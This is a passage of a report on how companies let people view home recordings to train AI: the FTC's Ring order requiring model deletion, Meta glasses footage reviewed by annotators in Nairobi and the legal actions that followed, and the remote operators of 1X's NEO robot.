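| Early 2018 | Researchers could use only public videos and those of people who had agreed in writing, and engineers needed a business reason to open customers' videos |
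| February 2019 | Most employees and contractors needed the customer's consent to open a private video |

Written consent came from Ring's employees, its contractors, and their friends and families. Their homes were probably less varied than customers' homes, so Ring gave up footage of some unusual scenes in return for proper consent. The new rules also took time to work. In February 2018, a contractor in Ukraine built an unauthorised connection to Ring's systems to try to access customers' videos, and Ring learned of it only because an employee reported it.

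Before December 2017, Ring warned buyers of its security cameras only through a passage in the middle of its terms of service. The passage gave the company the right to use recordings for "product improvement and development", but did not mention that people would watch them. The agreement iRobot's testers signed had a similar omission, but the testers, unlike Ring's customers, knew they were taking part in a test.

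The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment*, which a federal judge signed on 16 June 2023, required Ring to pay $5.8 million. In April 2024, the FTC announced 117,044 refunds worth more than $5.6 million, or about $48 each. Some people never collected their money, and after a second round in August 2025, the FTC put the total for both rounds at more than $5.4 million. It then began sending bank payments to people who had not cashed a cheque or accepted a PayPal transfer.

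### What it means to delete a model

The order also gave Ring 30 days to destroy recordings from before March 2018 that employees or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research. Ring had 90 days to destroy the face embeddings it had collected before that date. A face embedding is a list of numbers that software computes from a picture of a face and uses to tell whether two pictures show the same person. Ring also had 90 days to destroy any model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" from the annotated recordings.

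The last requirement is the unusual one. Deleting a video is not enough to remove its effect on a model, because training has already changed the model's internal numbers, called weights. At each step, a program computes:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient measures how the error on the current examples would change if each weight were slightly larger. It depends on the old weights, which already reflect every earlier example, so one video affects every later training step.

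Nobody can simply subtract a video from a trained model, as a toy model with a single weight shows. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the value of each example in turn. If the examples are 4, 8 and 6, the weight goes to 2, then 5, then 5.5. Subtracting the first example's step of 2 gives 3.5, but a model that had never seen that example would have gone from 0 to 4 and then to 5. The right correction is easy to work out here, but in a network with millions of weights and a complicated error function, the dependable method is to discard the model and train a new one on the recordings the company is allowed to use.

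Ring has to find every affected model, which is easy only if it kept good records. Suppose it trained a person detector on boxes drawn in Ukraine in 2017. Its engineers might later have used the detector's weights as the starting point for a better model. They might also have used the detector to label new videos from people who had consented, then trained a third model on those labels. The order covers the first detector and the second model, which came partly from the same annotations. The third is harder to classify because it was not trained on the old videos, but its labels depended on them. The order applies to models that Ring has identified or could reasonably identify as affected, so it may cover fewer models if Ring kept poor records.

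The company then has to remove the copies of the model. Besides the one in use, there may be backups, experimental versions and copies on customers' cameras, which would take a software update to remove. If the model produces the alerts that customers pay for, the company needs to have a replacement ready first.

The order exempts models that are "technically infeasible" to delete, but it doesn't define that phrase. For Ring to use this exemption, its chief executive had to name the models and explain the difficulty in a sworn statement to the FTC. Ring also had to swear that it had completed the deletions. These statements go to the FTC, so customers can't tell from the order how many models Ring destroyed, if any.

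Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The case for it is that a fine alone would let a company keep what it gained by breaking the law. The FTC's Alexa settlement of the same year instead bars Amazon from using voice data that a customer has asked it to delete.

Having to delete the models probably did Ring little harm, because the order came more than five years after the company had stopped using customers' private videos for research, and most models from 2017 would have been obsolete by then. If the FTC had acted in 2018, the same order could have removed the software that Ring was showing to buyers. Deletion also can't help people whose videos strangers had already watched or copied.

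The order is also narrower than the FTC's press release, which said Ring would have to delete any customer videos it had obtained before 2018. The final order covers only videos that people had reviewed and annotated for research. This makes sense for customers who wanted to keep their old recordings, but it means Ring did not have to delete a video that a contractor had opened out of curiosity.

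### Who may watch Ring videos now

Until June 2043, an FTC order allows Ring to let employees or contractors view a customer's private recording only when the law requires it, to investigate suspected illegal activity, to defend Ring's legal rights, to prevent harm or financial loss, or when an authorised user of the camera has expressly agreed. Of these exceptions, only the user's agreement covers labelling videos to train a model.

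Ring has to explain the review in a separate notice that customers can't easily miss, and customers have to agree through a clear step other than accepting the terms of service. Reviewers must have training and must confirm that they will watch a recording only for the stated purpose. Ring must log each time somebody opens a recording, and an independent assessor checks the whole programme every two years. With such logs, Ring could have noticed in 2017 that one employee was watching recordings of bedrooms for an hour or more a day.

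The rules don't cover videos that a customer has made public or given to someone else, so Ring may still have annotators label clips from the Neighbors app without asking for further consent. Where consent is required, only an authorised user of the account has to give it. A babysitter or a neighbour's child on the recording has no say, and neither does a visitor who sets off a smart speaker.

Ring also had to email everyone who had held an account before February 2018. The email's text, attached to the order, says that too many employees and contractors had access to videos and that a limited number of employees had watched some without permission. It does not mention that people had labelled customers' videos to train software or that Ring had to delete models; customers would have had to follow the link to the settlement to learn this.

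### How hacking differs from annotation

Hackers have also watched people through Ring cameras and Ecovacs vacuums, and news reports often discuss this together with AI training. Different safeguards work against hackers and annotators, because hackers get around the company's controls while annotators use access the company has granted.

At Ring, most attackers used passwords that people had reused from other websites, a method called credential stuffing. Others used software to guess passwords by trying large numbers of them. The FTC counted more than 55,000 US customers whose accounts were compromised between January 2019 and March 2020. In at least 910 accounts, the intruders did more than log in, for example by watching stored or live video. About 40% of the 1,250 devices in those accounts were indoor models, although indoor models were a small part of Ring's range. Some intruders spoke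 through the cameras to insult children or threaten their parents.

Two-factor login, which requires a code from the customer's phone as well as a password, would have stopped many of these attacks. Ring introduced it as an option in May 2019, and fewer than 2% of customers turned it on that year. It would not have kept the annotators in Ukraine from seeing recordings, because they did not need a customer's password. Encryption protects stored files from a thief who copies them, but not from annotators, because the company has to decrypt a video before they can label it.

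The Ecovacs break-in was a demonstration in which a researcher took over a robot vacuum in October 2024 with its owner's agreement. Ecovacs had received a warning about the flaw but had not fixed it, according to the OECD's *Robot Vacuum Security Breach Exposes Privacy Risks* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Leaving the improvement programme would not have protected the owner, because the flaw gave access to the robot itself.

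A company that stores recordings for training exposes customers to both risks. Hackers could steal any recording it keeps, including those that customers believe they have deleted. A vacuum that discards its pictures after use leaves none for annotators to label or hackers to steal, though someone who takes control of the robot can still look through its camera.

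## Home footage from Meta's glasses reviewed in Nairobi

Meta sells camera glasses under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. They film from the wearer's eye level, and people can wear them into the bedroom and bathroom. In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that annotators in Nairobi had seen recordings from the Ray-Ban model in which people undressed, used the toilet or had sex. The annotators worked for the Kenyan outsourcing firm Sama. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses say they see users’ most intimate* dates the report to 27 February.

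### Which recordings go to Meta

How Meta treats a picture depends on why it was taken. If the wearer takes a photo or video to keep, the file stays on the glasses until the wearer imports it to a phone. Meta (2026) told customers that "You, and only you" can see these pictures, unless the customer shares them. Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a question-and-answer sheet for shop staff, adds that Meta does not use them to develop its AI, even if the wearer took them with a voice command.

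If the wearer asks the assistant about something in view, such as the name of a plant, the glasses take a picture and Meta's servers analyse it. Meta stores that picture, but it never appears in the wearer's camera roll, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*. Live AI, which lets the wearer hold a continuous conversation about the surroundings, can also send video clips.

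| Recording | Where it goes | Who may see or hear it, according to Meta | How the wearer can prevent this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or video for the wearer's own gallery | Glasses, then phone | Only the wearer | Nothing needed |
| The same, with "cloud media" turned on | Also Meta's servers, for 30 days | Meta says it does not train AI on it | Leave the setting off |
| Picture or video for the AI assistant | Meta's servers | Contractors may review it | Avoid the assistant's camera features |
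| Voice command | Meta's servers, for up to a year | Trained reviewers may hear it | Delete it in the app; in the EU, turn storage off |

The cloud setting exists because some features, such as sending a photo to a friend by voice, need a copy on a server, according to Meta's *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses*. MacRumors (2025) wrote in April that Meta could also train AI on media sent to its cloud, but Meta has since told Engadget that it does not do this. The privacy policy in force since October 2025 fits Meta's statement better, because it mentions the cloud copies only as a way to provide extra features.

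### How the glasses take pictures by accident

Like a smart speaker, the glasses listen for a wake word, "Hey Meta", and can mistake other sounds for it. At first, a false activation rarely produced a picture. UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* explains that when visual queries arrived in early 2024, the wearer had to say "look and tell me" before the glasses would use the camera. In late 2024, Meta updated the assistant to work out from the question whether it needed a picture. Wearers no longer had to remember the phrase, but after a false activation the assistant could mistake ordinary talk for a question about something in view.

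An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that five million people wear the glasses and each pair wakes by mistake once a week. If one false activation in 1,000 happens to be followed by something like "look and tell me", the glasses take 5,000 accidental pictures a week. If one in 20 is followed by something like a question about the surroundings, they take 250,000. Suppose also that Meta sends 0.2% of these to reviewers, the share that Google gave for Assistant audio in 2019, and that one in 50 shows somebody naked or on the toilet. The reviewers would then see:

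250,000 × 0.002 × 0.02 = 10 intimate pictures a week

Before the update, they would have seen one every five weeks. The risk to an individual wearer from each false activation would still be tiny, about one in 500,000, but reviewers would come to regard these pictures as a normal part of the job. The true number could be higher if Meta prefers to send reviewers requests its assistant handled badly, because an accidental picture comes with no sensible question for the assistant to answer.

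### The newspapers' evidence

The Swedish reporters and Naipanoi Lepapa, a freelance journalist in Kenya, interviewed more than 30 Sama employees at various levels. Several had labelled video, images or speech for Meta, but others had worked on different projects, so fewer than 30 had first-hand knowledge of the glasses. Their accounts are good evidence that reviewers saw intimate recordings, since several people described similar things and risked their jobs by doing so. But the accounts can't show how common such recordings were, because workers are more likely to remember a naked person than the many ordinary pictures of kitchens and plants they see.

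Former Meta employees in the United States told the newspapers that they had watched annotators at work on several Meta projects. They could confirm from the client's side that people did this labelling, but those who saw other projects couldn't confirm what was in the recordings from the glasses.

The newspapers also interviewed shop staff and tested the network traffic. The interviews are evidence of what customers hear before they buy, but sales assistants have no way to know where Meta sends a picture. A traffic test can show when data leave the phone and which servers receive them, so it could show that the app contacts Meta when the owner thinks everything stays on the phone. But encryption normally hides the content, and the test can't track a picture after it reaches Meta, so it provides no direct evidence about Nairobi.

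The reporters did not see the recordings or the rooms where people labelled them, so their evidence is weaker than in the Roomba and Google Assistant cases, where journalists obtained screenshots and played clips back to the people in them. This is partly because Sama kept tighter control of the recordings. UploadVR reports that workers could not bring recording devices into the building, so no clip seems to have got out for a journalist to check.

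Meta told Engadget that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with its AI, and that it filters the data first. So Meta does not dispute that people look at some of the pictures. The evidence for what those pictures showed and how well the filter worked comes mainly from the workers.

### What the workers described

Annotators labelled objects in pictures and videos so that Meta's models could learn to recognise what the glasses capture. eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* says they also read transcripts of conversations to check whether the assistant had answered correctly. To check an answer such as "that is a fern", a reviewer has to see the plant, and the picture also shows the room around it.

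Besides nudity and sex, workers reported seeing bank cards, private documents and people watching pornography. In one clip, glasses that a man had left on a bedside table filmed his partner. A worker quoted by Fortune (2026) doubted that people in such recordings knew about them, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording."

A false activation alone is unlikely to explain the bedside clip, because it would usually produce a single picture. If Meta is right that nobody else sees ordinary gallery videos, the clip can't have been one of those either. The owner most likely forgot to end a Live AI session, but he may instead have shared the video with the assistant later, perhaps without watching it to the end. If neither happened, Meta's description of the gallery is incomplete. The newspapers' evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct, though Meta's logs probably would.

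A white light on the frame comes on when the glasses film, and according to Sunglass Hut it stays on throughout a Live AI session. The light can warn people who are looking at the glasses and know what it means. It would help less in the bedroom, where a partner may assume that glasses on a table are off. The light also looks the same whether the footage stays on the wearer's phone or goes to a reviewer.

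Meta says it blurs faces and number plates before people review the pictures. Workers said the software sometimes failed and left faces visible, and even a low failure rate leaves many visible faces in a large enough collection. When the blurring works, a partner's tattoo, the name on a bank card or a family photograph on the wall can still identify a household, and annotators can still see strangers naked.

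Meta treats voice recordings differently. Its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) says that Meta changes the pitch before reviewers listen. This makes a speaker harder to recognise but leaves the words clear, so reviewers can still check what somebody said. They can also hear any name or address spoken aloud.

### Working under a duty of confidentiality

Sama's annotators worked in an office under supervision, unlike the Venezuelans who labelled Roomba pictures at home. Meta says in its voice notice that reviewers must follow strict privacy and security rules, and that monitored systems give them only the information they need for the task. Supervision and monitoring make it much harder for an annotator to post a screenshot on Facebook, but they do not reduce what the annotator sees.

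The workers also had to keep what they saw confidential, which protects the people in the recordings from gossip and leaks. But it also makes it risky for workers to tell outsiders that the filter is failing, and the wearer has no other way to find out. Most of the interviewees stayed anonymous because of this duty, so readers can't judge how directly each of them was involved in the work.

Several workers told the newspapers that the material made them uncomfortable. HapaKenya (2026) goes further, calling the results of the work "often" traumatizing. Stronger evidence of trauma at Sama comes from an earlier group of workers who moderated violent posts for Meta's social networks. A lawsuit in 2024 alleged severe post-traumatic stress, depression and anxiety among 140 of them. Pictures from people's homes are mostly much milder, so those claims are weak evidence of trauma among the annotators,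 although both groups had limited control over what appeared next on their screens.

### What wearers had agreed to

During setup, wearers can choose whether to share what Meta calls "Additional Data". Meta says in its help pages that this covers information about how people use the device, but not photos and videos. Wearers who decline might therefore wrongly assume that they have settled whether strangers can see their pictures. Fortune attributed the workers' access to users who "opt into data sharing for AI training purposes", which makes the sharing sound more voluntary than Meta's own documents do.

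Under the privacy policy for the glasses (Meta, 2025), Meta may use pictures and voice recordings to improve its products, including its AI models, whenever people use the assistant. The Decoder and UploadVR both report that users can't turn this off. They can switch off the assistant and take photos with the button, as MacRumors recommends, but then they lose the feature that distinguishes the glasses from a cheaper camera.

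The policy discloses human review more clearly for voice than for pictures. Its section on the glasses says that "trained reviewers" process voice recordings and transcripts, and that Meta shares these with outside vendors. For pictures, the section says only that Meta may use them for improvement and share them with third parties as described in its AI terms. Those terms, a separate document, say that Meta may review people's exchanges with its AI, either automatically or manually, meaning by a person.

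A wearer who reads both documents can therefore infer that a person may see a picture taken for the assistant. This is more than iRobot's testers could learn from the agreements that journalists saw. But few people would picture an office in Nairobi when they read "manual" or "third parties." Engadget's reporter, who has covered the glasses since 2021, writes that Meta doesn't make the human review clear when somebody uses an AI feature.

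Meta's position is that wearers clearly consent to human review. The company can argue this when someone deliberately asks the assistant a question, because the wearer accepted the terms and then chose to send the picture. The argument is much weaker when the glasses activate by mistake, because the wearer did not choose to send anything. Meta obscures this difference by describing people who "share content with Meta AI". Someone who asks what is written on a medicine bottle probably thinks of this as using the glasses, and someone whose glasses activated by mistake has not shared anything on purpose.

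Meta's public description is also less complete than its policies. The answers it published in July 2026, five months after the newspapers' report, list the AI assistant among the places people can share their pictures, but don't mention that contractors may then look at them. Sunglass Hut's staff sheet does give a direct answer about contractors. It also tells employees to acknowledge concerns honestly while "shifting the focus to photo privacy" and the light on the frame. This advice is accurate about gallery photos, but it steers the conversation away from the recordings that people review.

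Wearers could stop Meta from storing their voice recordings until April 2025, when the company removed the option, MacRumors reported. Engadget says that customers in the EU can still opt out because privacy law is stricter there. Apple moved in the opposite direction in 2019, when it made the storage of Siri audio opt-in.

Meta keeps voice recordings for up to a year unless the wearer deletes them sooner. It promises to delete false activations within 90 days of detecting them, so an accidental recording made on 1 January and detected on 1 March may stay until the end of May. If Meta's systems never detect the mistake, the ordinary one-year limit applies.

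People who are blind or have low vision have the most to lose from these terms. Meta promotes the assistant to them, and they may use it many times a day to read letters or find things at home. They can't easily check whether a bank statement or another person is in view before asking it a question. Engadget advises people to avoid the AI features around personal documents, but reading such documents is one of the main reasons a blind person might want the glasses.

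Bystanders filmed by the glasses aren't asked to accept any terms. In a staff sheet, Sunglass Hut says the wearer is responsible for getting consent before filming someone. A wearer can ask a guest's permission to take a photo, but can't ask about review by contractors without knowing that it happens. Sunglass Hut also names Meta as the data controller in the sheet, so Meta must justify the review under European law, including the rules on sending recordings to countries such as Kenya.

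The sheet gives 27 May 2026 as the date Meta began using EU customers' conversations with the assistant. If that is right, most of what the annotators had seen by February presumably came from outside the EU. But a sheet written for sales staff is weak evidence for the date, and a European wearer could not have relied on it at the time.

### The end of Sama's contract

Meta paused its work with Sama in March 2026 and then ended the contract. On 16 April, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*. Not all of them had labelled recordings from the glasses. TechMoran's *Sama to Lay Off Over 1,100 Workers in Nairobi* reported Sama's statement that "a significant number" worked on the part of the business that Meta had ended.

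Meta said it ended its work with Sama because Sama did not meet its standards, a criticism Sama rejected. Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* reports that Sama had tried to persuade Meta to stay. Sama's country lead, Annepeace Alwala, said changes in clients' programmes are common in the industry.

Critics suspect that Meta ended the contract because the workers had talked. The Next Web writes that such workers "lose their jobs when they talk about it," and HapaKenya mentions speculation that Meta was retreating from legal trouble in Kenya. The contract ended less than two months after the report, which fits these explanations. The timing fits Meta's explanation equally well, because a client that reads about failures at a vendor may investigate and find real ones. "Standards" could mean security, the treatment of staff or secrecy. Outsiders can't tell which explanation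 is right unless Meta identifies the standard and shows how Sama fell short of it.

The Oversight Lab, an organisation that works on technology regulation in Africa, said that the dismissed workers received six days' notice and that it was advising them on legal options. Sama said it was following the redundancy rules in Kenya's Employment Act. The disclosure harmed the workers more than it harmed either company's managers, and annotators elsewhere who see similar recordings now have a reason to keep quiet.

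Human review continued after Meta changed vendors. Meta's later statements describe review in the present tense, and in September 2026 a spokesperson said that it "works the same way as many other companies." Customers' pictures may now go to annotators at another firm. iRobot likewise kept using other vendors after it dropped Scale AI.

### Investigations in Kenya and the United Kingdom

Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner confirmed on 31 March 2026 that it was investigating possible privacy violations involving the glasses. HapaKenya reports that the office acted on its own initiative, so it did not need a complaint from someone in a recording, which matters because most of those people do not know that anyone in Nairobi has seen them. The Next Web also reports an investigation by a British regulator.

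Opening an investigation shows that a regulator takes the reports seriously, but it is not a finding that Meta or Sama broke the law. The Kenyan office can demand records and question managers, so it may be better placed than the newspapers were to establish the facts. But the end of the contract could make its work harder if former employees move away and Sama no longer has access to Meta's systems.

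### The American class action

Customers sued Meta in federal court in California in March 2026, mainly over its advertising. Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, reports that Meta marketed the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you," which the customers say concealed that contractors reviewed recordings. The complaint's account of Sama relies on the Swedish report, so it doesn't independently confirm what the workers said.

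To decide the case, a court would have to determine how an ordinary buyer would understand those words. Meta can point to the policies that mention reviewers. The customers can answer that people read the slogan on the box but seldom read through a series of policy documents. The customers don't need to prove that every recording was intimate. A buyer who would have paid less for the glasses, or not bought them, may have a claim even if reviewers saw nothing intimate in that buyer's recordings.

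An amended complaint of 31 August added people who never bought or wore the glasses. The plaintiffs argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded has not agreed to let people overseas inspect the recording. This is the strongest part of the new claim, since a bystander has seen at most a white light. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* that the claim concerns "millions" of bystanders. That number is plausible for people who have appeared in a picture taken for the assistant, because Meta says that millions wear the glasses every day. Reviewers must have seen far fewer bystanders if they receive only a sample.

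A customer can show a receipt and an account, but a bystander, such as a guest at a dinner party, can't easily prove that the host's glasses took a picture, that it went to Meta and that somebody in Nairobi opened it. Only Meta is likely to have records of this, probably under the host's account. If Meta's blurring worked well, identifying the people in the picture would be even harder.

More people joined the litigation in September. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* describes dozens of consumers suing together, while MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) reports a handful of lawsuits and more than 70 users suing. These counts may overlap, so adding them could overstate the number of claimants. The users in MediaPost's account say the glasses captured intimate footage of them and exposed it to reviewers abroad. They will probably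 need Meta's records too to prove that the footage was exposed to reviewers.

Sellers (2026), in *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land*, describes a 230-page complaint that combines wiretapping and product-defect claims. Wiretapping law covers recording or intercepting communications without the necessary consent, so it fits conversations captured when the glasses activate by mistake. A product-defect claim treats the glasses as faulty, for example because they start recording too easily. The two kinds of claims could lead to different remedies, since better consent screens would address much of the wiretapping claims but would not fix a badly designed wake word. Sellers adds that insurers are narrowing their cover for data gathering and generative AI, so smaller makers of similar devices may have to pay for such claims themselves.

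Meta denies the allegations and says it will fight them. Hong reported on 4 September that nobody had proved them in court. In the statement denying them, Meta confirmed that it may review what people send to its AI, so the dispute is mainly about whether customers knew, whether the filtering worked and whether the law required Meta to do more.

### The German proceedings

In Germany, the glasses have led to a criminal complaint and a lawsuit by a consumer association. Anyone there can file a criminal complaint to request that prosecutors look into a possible offence, so the filing alone is not evidence against Meta.

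The association's suit could have more effect on how Meta treats its customers. German consumer associations can ask a court to forbid an unlawful contract term or a misleading advertisement without finding a customer who has suffered a loss. This avoids much of the difficulty the American claimants face, because a court can judge the wording of Meta's terms without knowing whose pictures the annotators in Nairobi saw.

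## Remote operators and data collection by home humanoids

Strangers may see inside a home through a household humanoid's cameras, first when a remote operator steers the robot and later when annotators review the recording. The main example is NEO, a 30-kilogram robot from the Californian company 1X. It folds laundry, tidies shelves and fetches things, sometimes by itself and sometimes controlled remotely by a person wearing a virtual-reality headset.

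### Why a robot with arms needs more than labelled pictures

An annotator can help a robot vacuum avoid socks by drawing boxes round them. A robot with hands has to pick the sock up, and a box contains no information about how far to reach, when to close the fingers or what to do if the sock slips. The robot therefore learns from sequences that pair each camera view with the movement a person made next. Here is an invented example of a robot taking a mug from a dish rack:

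| Time | Camera view | State of the robot | Operator's next command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Mug handle 2 cm from the hand | Hand open | Move forward 2 cm |
| 0.5 s | Fingers on both sides of the handle | Hand open | Close fingers |
| 1.0 s | Fingers touching the handle | Hand closed | Raise arm |

The model learns to predict the operator's next command, which is often a set of joint angles, according to Potter. Training reduces this quantity:

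error = average of (predicted command − operator's command)²

Engineers call this behavioural cloning, because the model copies what a person did. It needs a great many commands. *Helix*, by the American robot maker Figure, describes a control model that produces 200 actions a second. At that rate, folding a shirt for two minutes takes 24,000 commands. No annotator could add them afterwards by watching the video, but an operator produces them by doing the chore.

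A robot trained this way does well in situations close to its recordings, but small errors can carry it into unfamiliar ones. Suppose loading a dishwasher takes 40 movements, and the robot gets each one right 98% of the time but can't recover from a mistake. It will finish the job in about 45% of attempts (0.98^40). At 99% per movement, it will finish in about 67%. Smooth demonstrations contain no examples of recovery, so makers also want recordings in which something goes wrong and a person corrects it.

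### From a failed chore to a software update

According to the launch announcement *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), a NEO owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through a chore it doesn't know, and the robot learns as it does the chore.

At the agreed time, the operator puts on a headset, a Quest 3 according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. They see the kitchen through NEO's cameras and move its arms. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so they may need several attempts to handle the dish. The system logs the video and the robot's movements together.

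A person or a program must then divide the log into steps, marking where "pull out the lower rack" ends and "turn the dish on its side" begins. The robot needs these descriptions to connect a spoken request with the right movements, and the operator's commands don't supply them. 1X seems to use people for at least part of this work. A 1X job advertisement describes a manager responsible for data labelling, and an advertisement on the job site Jobera lists helping to annotate sessions as a duty of robot operators.

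Engineers add the useful parts of the log to the training data and train a new model. In an early account of its methods, 1X said it could fix a failure without changing the algorithm by collecting new examples where the model fails and retraining on them. It also said its engineers spend a lot of time reviewing the data. If the new model passes its tests, 1X can send it to every NEO as a software update.

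An operator, an annotator and an engineer may all see the same kitchen. Cluttered and unusual homes probably account for a disproportionate share of the recordings, because robots fail there more often.

### Price and deliveries

NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months. 1X opened pre-orders in October 2025 and planned to deliver mainly in the United States in 2026 and elsewhere from 2027. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that production had started at a factory in Hayward, California, with the first private deliveries due by the end of the year. According to Contrary Research's *1X*, a company profile for investors, consumer deployments have since begun. Neither source gives the number of homes with a NEO, which could be a handful or hundreds.

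Accounts of how much NEO does by itself also differ. In October 2026, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра wrote in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* ("Humanoids have finally come to apartments, but with one awkward catch") that an operator in a headset controls NEO. According to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), 1X's product page states that NEO "works autonomously by default". Both could be roughly right if NEO opens doors by itself but needs an operator for laundry. 1X could resolve the disagreement by publishing the share of chores its operators do.

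### What an operator can see and hear

NEO owners use an app to decide when an operator may take control and for which tasks, and they can block any control they have not approved, according to The Jerusalem Post. This gives them an advantage over Ring customers in 2017, who had no way to know when somebody in Ukraine opened a video. Because NEO owners know when an operator will be connected, they can put away bank statements beforehand. The operator also hears what the robot's microphones pick up, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, so the household has to be careful about what it says as well.

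The approval covers live viewing. It is less clear what 1X stores when NEO works by itself, and those recordings would show the same rooms when nobody expects to be watched. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a NEO head without a body, which could sit on a mantelpiece all day. What 1X stores would matter even more for that device.

1X also promises "no-go" zones, which The Robot Report describes as parts of the home where the robot will never go. An owner who makes the bedroom a no-go zone gives up the robot's help with chores there, but its cameras can still capture the room from the hallway if the door is open. Software could black out that part of the picture, but the published descriptions mention only the robot's movements.

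Reports differ on how much of a person the software blurs. The Robot Report mentions faces, while The Jerusalem Post writes that the software can blur whole figures. If it blurs only faces, an operator could still see the body of someone who walks past undressed. Neither kind of blurring hides a prescription or a letter, and an operator tidying a desk would almost certainly see the papers on it.

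Blurring live video is also harder than blurring a stored recording. The software must process each frame before the operator sees it, and any delay makes the robot harder to steer. The published descriptions concern the operator's view, so it is unclear whether 1X also blurs the stored copy. 1X has a reason to leave that copy unblurred, because a robot must learn where people's hands are to pass them objects such as cups.

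None of these controls is designed to prevent misuse by members of the household. 1X advertises that owners can pilot NEO from anywhere with a phone and a VR device. An owner could use this to spy on a partner or open their drawers. An intruder with the owner's password could do the same, and intruders have already spied on people through Ring's cameras this way.

There is no documented leak of recordings from NEO. OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025) lists the robot as a hazard with the note "No actual harm reported yet", but that entry dates from the launch, before any customer had received one. The lack of documented leaks is still weak evidence that the safeguards work, because deliveries began so recently and a leak can go unnoticed for years. The magazine discovered the Roomba pictures two years after they were posted.

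### Who the operators are

BGR reports that 1X employees operate the robots from the company's headquarters in California. The technology blog Boxmining also describes them as vetted employees based in the United States. 1X's job advertisement refers to a "large, distributed team of operators", so they may not all work in one building. The advertisement doesn't show that any of them work abroad or for an outside vendor.

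If 1X does employ all its operators, it has closer control over them than iRobot had over Scale AI's workers, but cost may make this hard to maintain. If an operator cost $30 an hour, a customer's $499 a month would pay for less than 17 hours, or about half an hour a day, with nothing left for the robot. At $2 an hour, the top of the range GIZ gives for the lowest-paid data workers, it would pay for 250 hours. An operator needs more skill than somebody drawing boxes and would earn more, but the incentive to hire in poorer countries is still strong.

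Distance makes live control from abroad harder. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, and Nairobi is roughly 15,000 kilometres from California, so an operator there would see the result of each movement at least 0.15 seconds late, before any delay from the video software. That lag makes tasks such as holding a glass awkward. It doesn't affect the labelling of stored sessions, so a maker that promises to keep its operators in the United States could still send recordings of the home to annotators abroad.

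Fortune (2025) reported that Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, argued that the robot is safer than a human cleaner because the company monitors all its operators. The monitoring may well deter theft and snooping. But an operator's session leaves a recording that people the customer never approved can open later, whereas a cleaner normally leaves with only a memory of the home and is someone the household can get to know.

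### What customers agree to

People who pre-ordered a NEO accepted 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), which include consent to the company's privacy policy. The version of 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) from the day before the launch covers website visits, orders and contact details, but does not mention the robot's cameras, its operators or the training of AI models. Neither document explains who may look into the customer's home.

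The rules may be in the Terms of Sale, which customers see only when 1X invites them to complete the purchase. They can cancel and recover their deposit until 14 days after that invitation, so they can read the terms before paying the rest of the $20,000. That is better than learning the rules during setup, but people who have waited a year for a robot may be reluctant to cancel.

1X was more open in public than in these documents. According to The Jerusalem Post, Børnich said that anyone who pre-ordered would have to agree to let human operators look into their home so that the company can collect training data. Yet in its published answers to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X promises that those who don't want to help improve NEO "can always opt out". 1X also says it does not sell the data or use it to profile customers.

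The two statements are compatible if a customer can accept an operator for a chore and refuse to let 1X train on the session. It is unclear how much customers can refuse. Boxmining writes that users can opt out of data sharing entirely, while BGR mentions only "certain" practices. An opt-out also leaves training on for everyone who does nothing, whereas since 2019 Apple has kept Siri audio only from users who opt in. A customer who opts out after six months can't take back what earlier sessions contributed to the model, because deleting recordings doesn't undo the training done on them. The FTC ordered Ring to destroy models as well as videos for the same reason.

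### What an independent test showed

Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before its launch, while a person controlled it remotely. The robot nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt, according to Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). In the newspaper's video, quoted by Token Runner, the operator says they are "in a different room in the building".

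The test showed what the robot could do, but not how well its privacy controls work. The operator was in the same building, so nobody was looking into a customer's home over the internet, and the published excerpts don't describe Stern trying the blurring or the no-go zones. Both remain company promises until somebody tests them in an ordinary household with children, guests and open doors.

In October 2025, 1X and its reviewers largely agreed about how autonomous NEO was. Marques Brownlee, a technology reviewer who commented on the newspaper's test but had not tried NEO, noted that 1X had marked two scenes, answering the door and putting away dishes, as autonomous. Børnich replied that everything marked as AI was fully autonomous, and that 1X hoped to ship a "mostly fully autonomous robot in 2026".

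1X later announced a new model that it said lets NEO act across "countless scenarios". The press release describes the robot as starting to learn on its own, which 1X called a "paradigm shift". A test in a customer's home would be much better evidence of these abilities. If Компьютерра is right about October 2026, 1X has not yet met its target.

### Filming in Brookfield's apartments

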